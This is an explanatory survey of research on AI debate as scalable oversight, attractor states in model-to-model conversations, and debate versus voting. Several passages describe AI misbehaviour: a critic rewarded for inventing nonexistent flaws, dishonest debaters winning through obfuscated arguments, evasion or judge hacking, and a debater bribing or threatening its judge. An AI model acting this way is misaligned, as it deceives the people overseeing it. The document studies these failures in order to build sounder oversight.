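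Mathematical proofs have no final answer to compare, so in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts score proofs 0, 0.5 or 1 and trained a critic to match them. The critic's reward was 1 minus the gap between its score and the expert's. It could therefore earn the full reward for correctly scoring a flawed proof 0.5, even if the flaw it described did not exist. They trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real and multiplied the reward by that model's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores, although the model that gave these ratings had also supplied part of the reward. In the last two rounds of training, repeated checks by the models replaced the experts' scores.

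## The view that two opposed models let a weaker judge find the truth

A critic's objection may be wrong, and a person who could not assess the original answer may not be able to assess the objection. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed letting the first model reply to the objection, the second reply to that, and so on until the dispute reaches a point the judge can settle. They hoped this would let people supervise models far more capable than themselves.

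### The rules of the game

Two models receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the debate and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one model's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues designed it for training. Both models would play many debates and learn what wins, and afterwards people could use a model's opening answer without holding a debate.

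The rules don't force either model to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. In one example, two models called Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have chosen Bali before Alice's objection and Alaska after it, so the debate should continue until one side can say nothing more that could change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, Bob wins, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

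The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a game for people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a judge who can't see it has to decide which animal it shows. Each debater may reveal one pixel to the judge. Alice, who is truthfully arguing for a cat, says a certain spot is its green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass. Alice answers that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of the surrounding area. Every lie commits Bob to further claims about the picture, until the two disagree about a single pixel and Alice reveals it. In informal games, the honest player usually won. Irving and colleagues leave it to experiments to show whether the claim holds for other questions.

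### Checking one path

The full case for an answer can be a huge tree, in which each claim rests on several smaller claims. A debate follows only one path through the tree, because at each level the opponent picks one claim to dispute. Irving and colleagues' example is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice says there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Alice must split each disputed count into separate counts for the two halves of the range, and Bob chooses which one to challenge.

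| Disputed claim | Alice's split | Bob's challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 0 to 15 | 4 from 0 to 7, 3 from 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 3 primes from 8 to 15 | 1 from 8 to 11, 2 from 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 2 primes from 12 to 15 | 1 from 12 to 13, 1 from 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 1 prime from 14 to 15 | 14 is not prime, 15 is prime | 15 |

The judge checks that each split adds up and that 15 is not prime, since it is 3 × 5. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but if a total is false, at least one of its halves must be false. If Alice had said six, every challenge would have ended at a true statement and Bob would have lost. The judge tests one number instead of sixteen. With about a million numbers, twenty splits would be enough. But Bob has to know which half is false each time.

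### Which problems a judge can decide

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives a more general version of this argument. A method is polynomial if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size *n*, such as *n*². For *n* = 100, *n*² is 10,000, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, far too many steps for any computer. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program *H* that answers yes or no.

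Suppose first that Alice argues alone and submits one written argument *x* about the question *q*. The judge can confirm a "yes" whenever some *x* exists for which *H*(*q*, *x*) is yes. The problems that can be settled this way form the class NP. Solving a large sudoku is an example, because a completed grid may be hard to find but is easy to check.

Some true claims have no known short proof of this kind. To prove that the first player can win a board game, Alice would need a good reply to every possible defence, and a list of all the defences could be exponentially long. In a debate, Alice and Bob can just play the game while the judge checks the rules and the final score. In symbols, the claim has the form

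there is an *x*₁ such that for every *x*₂ there is an *x*₃ such that … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = yes

Alice chooses the values after "there is" and Bob chooses those after "for every". Alice can always win if the claim is true, whatever Bob chooses, and Bob can always win if it is false. By a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE can be written in this form with a polynomial number of turns. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. It includes all of NP, and theorists believe it is much larger than NP.

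The result assumes optimal play, which may require unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy. A judge can also decide everything in PSPACE with only one model, by asking it cleverly chosen random questions. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the single-model result fails if the reasoning depends on a black box that the judge can consult but not describe mathematically. Human judgement is such a black box, and the debate result still holds when the reasoning relies on it.

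### An experiment with a few pixels

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier trained to recognise digits from a few random non-black pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debate, two search programs that could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits it rated more likely.

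When the liar had to choose a wrong digit in advance, the honest side won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted an image as a win only if the honest side won all nine. When the liar could instead win with any wrong digit the judge ended up choosing, the honest side won on 74.4% of images with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

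The 2018 experiment compared debate with random pixels, so it could not show whether a single program choosing the pixels would have done as well. A 2026 rerun, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, adds that comparison, called consultancy, and shows the judge 4 of 36 squares of each image. When the judge had learned only from random squares, a consultant's answers became less accurate the harder it searched for squares that would persuade the judge, with losses of 3.1% to 22.8% across six sets of images. Accuracy under debate stayed about the same, but was never more than 2.9% better than with a consultant that chose squares at random.

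When the researchers trained the judge on the squares each method selected, debate and consultancy did about equally well. The opponent therefore seems to have protected a naive judge from manipulation, which is useful, but the experiment showed little sign of the extra power that the complexity argument predicts.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting game, Bob wins by knowing which half of a false claim is false. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), found that real debaters often don't know this. They had people debate physics problems before human judges. At first, dishonest debaters won by evading questions or using ambiguous words, but rule changes dealt with both tactics. To deal with ambiguity, the new rules let the opponent cross-examine a saved copy of the debater about what a statement had meant, so the debater could not choose a convenient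 meaning later.

The researchers found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which ones. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater runs a standard test showing that the number has smaller factors and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that no prime factor lies below *X* and none lies above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which without factoring the number, and no practical way to do that is known. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the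 ranges, and almost any small range the judge checks will contain no factor. The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying that some step must be wrong without saying which.

A judge might learn to distrust obfuscated arguments, but in the physics debates Barnes and Christiano could not find a way to tell them from honest ones, which were also long and depended on many steps. One honest argument had about 30 steps with less than half of it written out. The largest disagreement about any single claim was whether it was almost certain or 96% likely. Such small differences matter because 30 independent steps that are each 96% likely to be right have only a 29% chance of all being right. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano consider it unreasonable to expect that much certainty.

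They concluded that the hope of reaching PSPACE had been too optimistic for debaters with limited computing power. A debate can establish a conclusion if the argument for it is short enough to check in full. It can also do so if the argument would survive a few mistakes, because a false conclusion then requires many wrong steps and random checks will find one. They believe many important decisions aren't supported by either kind of argument.

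### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2023, avoids hidden flaws by having a debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent can find a wrong step and point to it, and the judge rules on that step alone. For a legal contract, a human rater would need to look at only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

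Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements needed stays constant as the task grows. They also extend the result to human judgements that vary at random, and formalise the extended theorem in the proof checker Lean.

The guarantee assumes that the model can write a complete argument that people could check. This is a serious restriction, because an expert or a model may have learned something from experience without being able to derive it in steps a layperson can follow. Even when a model can write such an argument, it has to spell out every detail, including undisputed ones. The original proposal was meant to avoid this work by examining only the disputed parts.

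Having one debater write out a computation and the other point to an error also reduces how much the judge must read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits a judge has to inspect. For a computation with *s* elementary steps, the judge needs at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. If there are about a million steps, 20 bits identify the disputed step, and three more give its result and its two inputs. More generally, for every problem that an efficient judge can decide through debate, the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only logarithmically with the question's size.

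This is very little reading, but the theorem assumes all-powerful debaters, so it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. It also doesn't account for how hard the final judgement is. Checking one elementary operation is trivial, but interpreting a disputed sentence in a contract may require an expert.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, describes a debate between Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator, in which Bob can win without finding the flaw in Alice's argument. Alice breaks a claim into smaller claims, and Bob gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. Alice's reward increases with the size of Bob's error, but only if she gets the direction right.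 In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates as the standard.

Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true part, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If Alice does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. Alice therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

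Bob could use the same tactic against a true claim, by casting a little doubt on every part. To prevent this, the protocol requires honest arguments to be stable. If each part has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most *ρ* × *ε*, where a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument. For example, suppose an argument concludes that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. The conclusion fails if a quarter of these favourable studies are wrong, because only half of all the studies then support the drug. An error rate of *ε* = 1/4 among the favourable studies could therefore reverse the conclusion with certainty, so *ρ* = 4.

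The protocol guarantees that an honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer every question in it can win against any Bob. It also guarantees that, for any dishonest strategy Alice uses, some Bob with comparable computing power can keep it from succeeding on average over many questions. To avoid accepting false claims, the protocol rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments.

The description "comparable" is accurate only when Alice splits each claim into a few parts. The proof's bound on Bob's work contains the factor *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts, which is 128 for two parts and more than ten billion for ten. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found the error, and a July 2026 revision corrects it.

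### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

Those three researchers and Brown-Cohen then found a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), one debater, Alice, divides a claim into parts and states which are true. The other, Bob, either picks a part for the next round or shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses.

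If Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, when fewer than half do, then at least a quarter of the papers she lists as supporting it do not. Bob therefore has at least a 25% chance of exposing a lie by checking one listed paper at random. If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single wrong paper would reverse the result. Bob would have to check all 50 to rule that out, so the rules count the argument as too sensitive.

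With *d* levels of argument, one debate exposes a lie with probability at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. For *ρ* = 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates would expose a lie with 95% probability. If each claim has 99 parts, checking the whole tree would mean examining about 970,000 (99³) claims. Unlike the prover-estimator protocol, this one makes honesty the best strategy on every individual question, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Extending debate to more fragile arguments would therefore require assumptions about how people judge.

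Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two equally able models and a reason for one of them to tell the truth. They show that a judge can instead question a single model and spot-check its claims, provided that the conclusion is stable, meaning that a small fraction of wrong human answers would not change it. This stability may explain much of the benefit that researchers had credited to the opponent. The single-model protocol requires a precise description of the whole computation at the start, whereas debaters can decide how to break up an argument as they go. Debate therefore keeps an advantage for open-ended questions, where nobody can write such a description in advance.

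### When the judge is wrong

These guarantees assume that the judge's rulings are correct. Suppose that the judge in the prime-counting game is wrong about only one of the 128 numbers from 0 to 127, and believes that 91, which is 7 × 13, is prime. Even if Alice counts the primes correctly, Bob can win. He chooses which half to challenge, so he can pick the half containing 91 seven times in a row, until only 91 is left and the judge wrongly rules against Alice.

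The digit experiment had a similar result. When the judge saw random pixels, its errors were spread over many digits, but in the debates, successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues worried that human judges would have similar weaknesses, because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) adds that a debater could try to bribe or threaten the judge, and that the promise or threat would only have to be believable.

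*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it. A judge can miss a flaw even when no one is manipulating it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), researchers examined 12 wrong verdicts on a set of reasoning problems. The judge model's faulty logic caused 11 of them, although the losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument.

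Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) analyse judge hacking, which means winning a judge's approval by exploiting its mistakes instead of being right. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, this analysis shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. Voudouris and colleagues also argue that high average accuracy is not enough, because a debater can steer toward the claims the judge assesses least reliably.

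Voudouris and colleagues suggest that a diverse jury might help, although a majority vote cannot correct a misconception that most of the jurors share. Carro and colleagues found this in tests with panels of identical judge models, and increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not help.

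## The view that repeated exchange carries text toward the models' own habits

Unlike debates, many exchanges between models have no question to settle and no judge. Some researchers think these exchanges end up revealing more about the models than about the subject. In their view, a model makes small changes to whatever text it receives, usually in the same direction. Over many steps the changes add up, and the text approaches an attractor state, a kind of text that repeated exchanges tend toward and then stay in.

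### A telephone game

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) built transmission chains in which the first model received a human-written text and each model passed its output to the next. Every model in a chain received the same instruction, which was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it for a new text, or continue it.

They tested six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-70B. In the main experiment, each chain consisted of copies of one model. For every combination of model, instruction and 20 starting texts, they ran five chains of 50 steps, or 1,800 chains in all. Programs then scored each text on four properties:

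- toxicity, the probability that the text is rude or disrespectful, from 0 to 1
- positivity, from −1 to 1
- difficulty, roughly the years of schooling a reader needs, estimated from sentence length and the share of difficult words
- length in characters

To find out whether the chains were heading somewhere, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line for each property:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

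The slope *s* measures how much of the difference between two starting texts is left after 50 steps. If *s* is 1, the whole difference remains, and if *s* is 0, none of it does. When *s* lies between −1 and 1, applying the rule repeatedly brings every text closer to the same value, *I* / (1 − *s*). Perez and colleagues call this value the attractor's position, and 1 − *s* its strength.

The same arithmetic works for single steps. Suppose each rewrite keeps 95% of a text's positivity score and adds 0.04. The fixed point is 0.04 / (1 − 0.95) = 0.8, because a text with that score loses 0.04 and gains 0.04 at each rewrite.

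| Starting score | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.435 | 0.022 | 0.700 |
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.321 | 0.738 |
| 0.9 | 0.895 | 0.860 | 0.808 |

No single rewrite changes a score by more than 0.065, which a reader would hardly notice. But after 50 steps, a text that started gloomy and one that started cheerful have almost the same score. Over the whole chain, *s* is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08, so the attractor's strength is about 0.92. A slight bias produces an extreme result only if each rewrite otherwise preserves almost everything. If each rewrite kept only half the score and still added 0.04, texts would settle at 0.08, which is nearly neutral.

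In the real chains, toxicity quickly fell to almost zero. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, presumably because rephrasing leaves less room for a model's own habits. The direction of change also differed between models. On average, GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B shortened texts, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them.

The result of a single step was often a poor predictor of the rest of the chain. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's first outputs were less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's were much less toxic.

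Toxicity had stronger attractors than any of the other three properties. Perez and colleagues suggest that this comes from training on human preferences. Nearly everyone dislikes toxic text, but people disagree more about how difficult a text should be, and probably about how long. The researchers compared the chat versions of two models with their base versions, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants. Assistant training seemed to strengthen the attractors for toxicity and weaken those for difficulty. The base versions settled at similarly low toxicity, possibly because developers had filtered their training data. The scale may also contribute. Most ordinary text scores near zero for toxicity, so a text that loses its few rude phrases ends up there, whereas ordinary text can be almost any length.

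The measure of strength reflects only how little the starting text matters in the end, so chains that ended at random values would also count as strongly attracted. The method also fits a straight line, which allows for only one attractor, but the positivity scores of the two Llama models gathered around two separate values. Still, when Perez and colleagues estimated the attractors from the first ten steps alone, the estimates broadly matched the texts after 50 steps.

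### Conversations that begin to repeat themselves

Two models can also drift without any instruction. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected two base models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B. They gave the first model an opening sentence, and each model then continued the other's latest output for 25 turns. The 50 opening sentences came from novels, news articles, scientific papers, Wikipedia and GPT-4o.

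In 35 of the 50 conversations, the models fell into a loop of the same or similar sentences. One conversation began with train stations at night and moved on to coffee shops. Then a model wrote "I like to go to the local grocery store" and repeated the sentence with the pharmacy, the post office, the library and the bank in place of the grocery store. Loops developed with all five kinds of opening sentence, some within a few turns and others only near the end. Once a loop started, it usually lasted. The other 15 conversations did not loop, but some moved far from the subject, for instance into computer code.

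The setup made loops hard to escape. Each model saw only the previous model's output, which was at most 50 tokens long. If those tokens were all repetition, nothing in the prompt could lead the conversation elsewhere. Models that see the whole conversation have more to work with, although they also see every earlier repetition.

Text can also become repetitive when only one model is involved. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that when a model repeatedly paraphrases its own output, the text eventually alternates between two versions. They attribute this to next-token prediction, which tends to reinforce patterns already in the text.

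### Each model has its own destination

Chat models with a subject to discuss usually stay coherent for longer, so their habits are harder to see. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) examined these habits in debates between seven models on 20 controversial topics. One debater supported a statement and the other opposed it, with the same kind of reference material for both. Each debate lasted 20 turns and had no judge. Ko and Geiping first paired each model with a copy of itself, then with other models.

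To compare the conversations, the researchers used a program that turns each reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers. Each embedding can be treated as a point in space, with texts of similar meaning close together. They subtracted the average embedding for each topic from the embeddings of the replies on that topic, to remove what all those conversations had in common.

Conversations between two copies of the same model started close together and moved apart, and each model's conversations tended to end in their own region. This also happened when both copies had the neutral role of "discussant", so the debate roles did not cause it. Repeated runs of selected pairings ended in similar places.

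The statistic that Ko and Geiping use to confirm the separation is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own endpoints. Every model scored above 1, with scores from 1.50 to 4.08, and Ko and Geiping take this to mean that the regions are separate. But the formula is equivalent to

score = 1 + (spread of the other model + squared distance between the centres) / own spread

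The score therefore cannot fall below 1, and two models with identical endpoints would score 2. The plots and repeated runs are better evidence than the score. Because the experiment subtracts the topic averages, it can show that a model has the same habits on many subjects, but not that those habits matter more than the subject.

In mixed pairs, most models ended somewhere between their own usual endpoint and their partner's. On Ko and Geiping's scale, 0 means that a model ended where it does with a copy of itself, and 1 means that it reached its partner's usual endpoint. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, with an average of 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, with 0.67. The models also moved away from the line between the two endpoints, by 0.73 to 0.89 on the same scale, so a mixed conversation is not just a blend of the two models' usual conversations.

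When two different models talked to each other, their last replies were on average 23.6% closer together than the endpoints of the conversations each had with itself. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano were 68.0% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash were about as far apart in both settings. Some of this convergence would probably occur even if neither model changed its habits, because both are responding to the same points in a shared conversation.

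The movement comes with recognisable changes in style. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, rated every turn for eight traits, such as agreement and flattery. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models, and its partners began to do so too. Partners of GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite became more flattering. Grok disagreed the most.

Changes in opinion, however, differed between models. After each turn, the models filled in a questionnaire about their position. The GPT, Gemini and Qwen models tended to become more neutral whichever side they had to defend, but Grok stayed strongly supportive. In the large communities that El and colleagues simulated, by contrast, opinion often drifted in one political direction.

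### When Claude talks to Claude

The best-known attractor state appeared when Anthropic connected two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". Anthropic described the tests in its May 2025 system card, a report on the testing of new models. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked and praised each other profusely and turned to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, and many contained Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or empty space representing silence. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reports that it emerged without intentional training.

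Across 200 of these 30-turn conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. One conversation contained 2,725 copies of a spiral emoji. In *Claude Finds God*, a July 2025 interview in Asterisk, a researcher who had set up such conversations recalls how startling it was to read them and find the same progression again and again.

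Later accounts sometimes overstate how often the conversations reached the final stage. Ko and Geiping, for example, apply the 90% figure to the entire progression, including the symbols at the end. Anthropic gives that figure only for the turn to philosophical discussion, and says that "most" conversations reached the cosmic themes.

The strangest text came mostly from conversations whose fixed length kept them going past a natural ending. When Anthropic allowed the copies to end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude, but they usually stopped before the spiritual stage.

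The pattern also appeared in conversations with a purpose. In automated tests by Anthropic, an auditor gave Claude a task or a role, sometimes a harmful one. Claude entered the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of these tests. In one, it began by planning a hidden computer network with cryptocurrency payments and ended by writing short verses in the style of Zen Buddhism.

Anthropic repeated the experiment with several generations of Claude for the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview. It ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model, with variations on the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The topics and endings had changed since the earlier experiment.

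| Model | Most common topic | Characteristic ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual affirmations and symbols (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | Exchanges of single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

The spiritual ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, Mythos Preview averaged 37, and Opus 4.5 averaged 0.2. In one conversation, two copies of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet and then tried to say goodbye. One promised not to answer if the other sent another symbol, and the other agreed that this would be the last word, but a turtle emoji followed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has no section on conversations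 of this kind.

Both research groups tested Claude Haiku 4.5. In 50% of Anthropic's open-ended conversations, it talked mostly about the conversation itself. Ko and Geiping found the same tendency when they gave it a controversial topic and a side to defend. Seeing the habit under such different instructions is good evidence that it comes from the model rather than the prompt.

### What might cause the drift

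Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, an essay from June 2025, explains the spiritual conversations as a small bias that grows through repetition. It compares them with an experiment in which ChatGPT repeatedly copies an image. Each copy looks nearly right, but after many copies, the people in the picture have become grotesque racial caricatures. The essay suggests that the image generator has a slight bias toward showing diverse people, and that each copy exaggerates the one before. Claude might have an equally slight bias toward spiritual subjects. Nobody would notice it in an answer about flatworm genetics, but it could take over a long conversation with no other purpose.

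This is the same mechanism as in the transmission chains, and it fits the gradual progression from philosophy to gratitude to silence. It doesn't explain why the bias is spiritual. The essay suggests that assistant training is the reason. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious. A model that has learned from human writing may associate these traits with someone who is "kind of a hippie", in the essay's words, and pick up that person's interests too.

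The results for newer models support the idea that training determines where the conversations end up. Anthropic used much the same set-up for each model, but the spiritual ending disappeared and others replaced it. These results do not show which part of the training was responsible. Anthropic describes the differences as distinct "personalities" but says it is unclear whether they are more than trained habits of style.

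Assistant training cannot be the whole explanation, because Maiti and colleagues' base models fell into loops without it. Unfamiliar input is another possible explanation. Assistants learn mainly from conversations in which a person wants something, and a conversation between two assistants with nothing to do is unlike most of these. Each odd reply also makes the next prompt a little odder. Once the input is far enough from anything in their training, the models might stop behaving like assistants and repeat text as base models do. Anthropic's observations partly fit this account. In some conversations, the copies began by inventing a small task, but they abandoned it within a few turns and then either tried to end the conversation or drifted into loops. The automated tests fit less well, because Claude had a task in them and still sometimes reached the spiritual state.

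Researchers can test this last explanation with Olmo, a family of open models whose developers publish checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of training. If models in long conversations simply reverted to behaving like base models, one would expect less repetition as assistant training progressed. In 30-turn conversations between copies of various checkpoints, repetition did not fall steadily. Early in the first stage of assistant training, when a model learns from example answers, the copies repeated words and short phrases. Later in that stage, they repeated whole paragraphs, and at one checkpoint all five conversations became exact loops. After the next stage, when the model learns from preferences between answers, the conversations were more varied and included programming tutorials and fantasy stories.

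The final stage of training was reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Early in this stage, the copies discussed physics and bioluminescent squid, but at a later checkpoint four of five conversations ended in calm, Zen-like text. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each checkpoint had only five conversations. Still, a loss of assistant habits does not easily explain why repetitive, meditative text returned so late in training. Its return suggests that assistant training can create attractors of its own, and makes it less likely that spiritual endings depend on something peculiar to Claude's character.

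## Whether discussion adds anything that a vote does not

Most group discussions between models end with a vote. An experimenter can see what the discussion changed by also holding that vote on the answers the models gave before reading each other's. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, did this with five copies of a model and found that the early vote already gave most of the improvement over a single answer. They also proposed a mathematical explanation, and several papers from 2026 look for ways to make discussion add more.

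### Voting before and after a discussion

Choi and colleagues used seven sets of questions, covering arithmetic, grade-school word problems, professional medicine, formal logic, common sense, the most likely continuation of a text, and which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless. They tried three formats. In the first, each copy read all the other copies' answers. In the second, each copy read only some of them. In the third, a central copy read all the answers and wrote the update. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, using whichever format and number of rounds did best for each model.

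| Model and questions | One copy | Vote on first answers | Best discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all seven sets | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B, all seven sets | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without arithmetic | 70.5 | 73.2 | 73.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B, without arithmetic | 60.2 | 69.7 | 67.4 |

Choosing the best discussion format after seeing the results favours discussion, yet the vote still scored higher on both averages. But the vote's lead with Qwen comes entirely from 100 arithmetic questions, where it scored 99% and the discussion 76%. The two methods tied across the other six sets. Each of those sets has 126 to 300 questions, so a gap of two or three points on any one of them could easily be chance. The experiment is good evidence that discussion is not worth the extra computation on such questions, but weaker evidence that voting is more accurate.

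The pattern held for stronger models. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on word problems and the best discussion 94.0%. With three copies of GPT-4, the two methods scored within about a point of each other on four question sets. When the copies had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, discussion scored 84.2% on medicine and the vote 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272. On word problems, discussion with different roles scored almost five points lower than the vote.

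Choi and colleagues also found that whether discussion or voting scores higher can depend on how a program extracts the answers. When they scored the word problems with the method Du and colleagues used in 2023, discussion scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When they told the copies to write the final answer in a fixed format, the vote scored 94.0% and discussion 88.7%. Some of discussion's early advantage may therefore have come from correct answers that the scoring program failed to recognise.

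*Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) compares groups of three to seven models with a single model. The groups wrote two to six times as much text. On MMLU, the single model scored 90.8% and the groups scored at most 92.6%. On questions about legal contracts, the single model scored 83.4% and the groups about 80%.

### A belief that stays the same on average

Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a simple mathematical model of how a copy changes its answer. Each copy has a count for every possible answer, and gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total. Whenever a copy reads an answer, it adds 1 to that answer's count.

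Suppose there are two possible answers, and a copy starts with a count of 2 for the right one and 1 for the wrong one. It answers correctly with probability 2/3. It then reads one answer from another copy with the same odds. With probability 2/3 that answer is right, the counts become (3, 1), and the belief in the right answer rises to 3/4. With probability 1/3 the answer is wrong, the counts become (2, 2), and the belief falls to 1/2. The expected new belief is

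(2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3

which is the belief the copy started with. The same holds for any counts. If the right answer has a share *p* of a total count *s*, and the copy reads *n* answers that are each right with probability *p*, the expected new share is (*ps* + *np*) / (*s* + *n*) = *p*. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is the usual example, since it goes up and down but is not expected to grow.

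The result applies to the accuracy of each copy, but discussion can still change the accuracy of the vote. For example, if three copies each have counts of (2, 1), a vote on their first answers is right with probability 20/27, or 74.1%. If every copy then reads all three answers, including its own, they all end up with the same belief in the right answer, which is 5/6, 2/3, 1/2 or 1/3 depending on how many answers were right. The average belief is still 2/3, but a second vote is right only 72.4% of the time, because the copies have all learned from the same three answers and an unlucky first round misleads them together.

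Real discussions only partly matched the model. Choi and colleagues paused some discussions of formal logic and ran the next round five times from the same point. Average accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points, as the model predicts. But over five full rounds, the Qwen copies' average accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. On arithmetic, accuracy was 81.4% for copies working alone and 54.0% by the first recorded round of discussion. A neutral process cannot explain these drops, so something in the exchange was lowering accuracy.

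The proof assumes that the copies start with the same belief and that either all of them read each other's answers or none do. More importantly, it assumes that every answer adds 1 to a count, however good the argument for it. Supporters of discussion would reject this assumption, because they expect a copy to follow a solution and notice a wrong step. The theorem shows what happens if copies count answers without judging them, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

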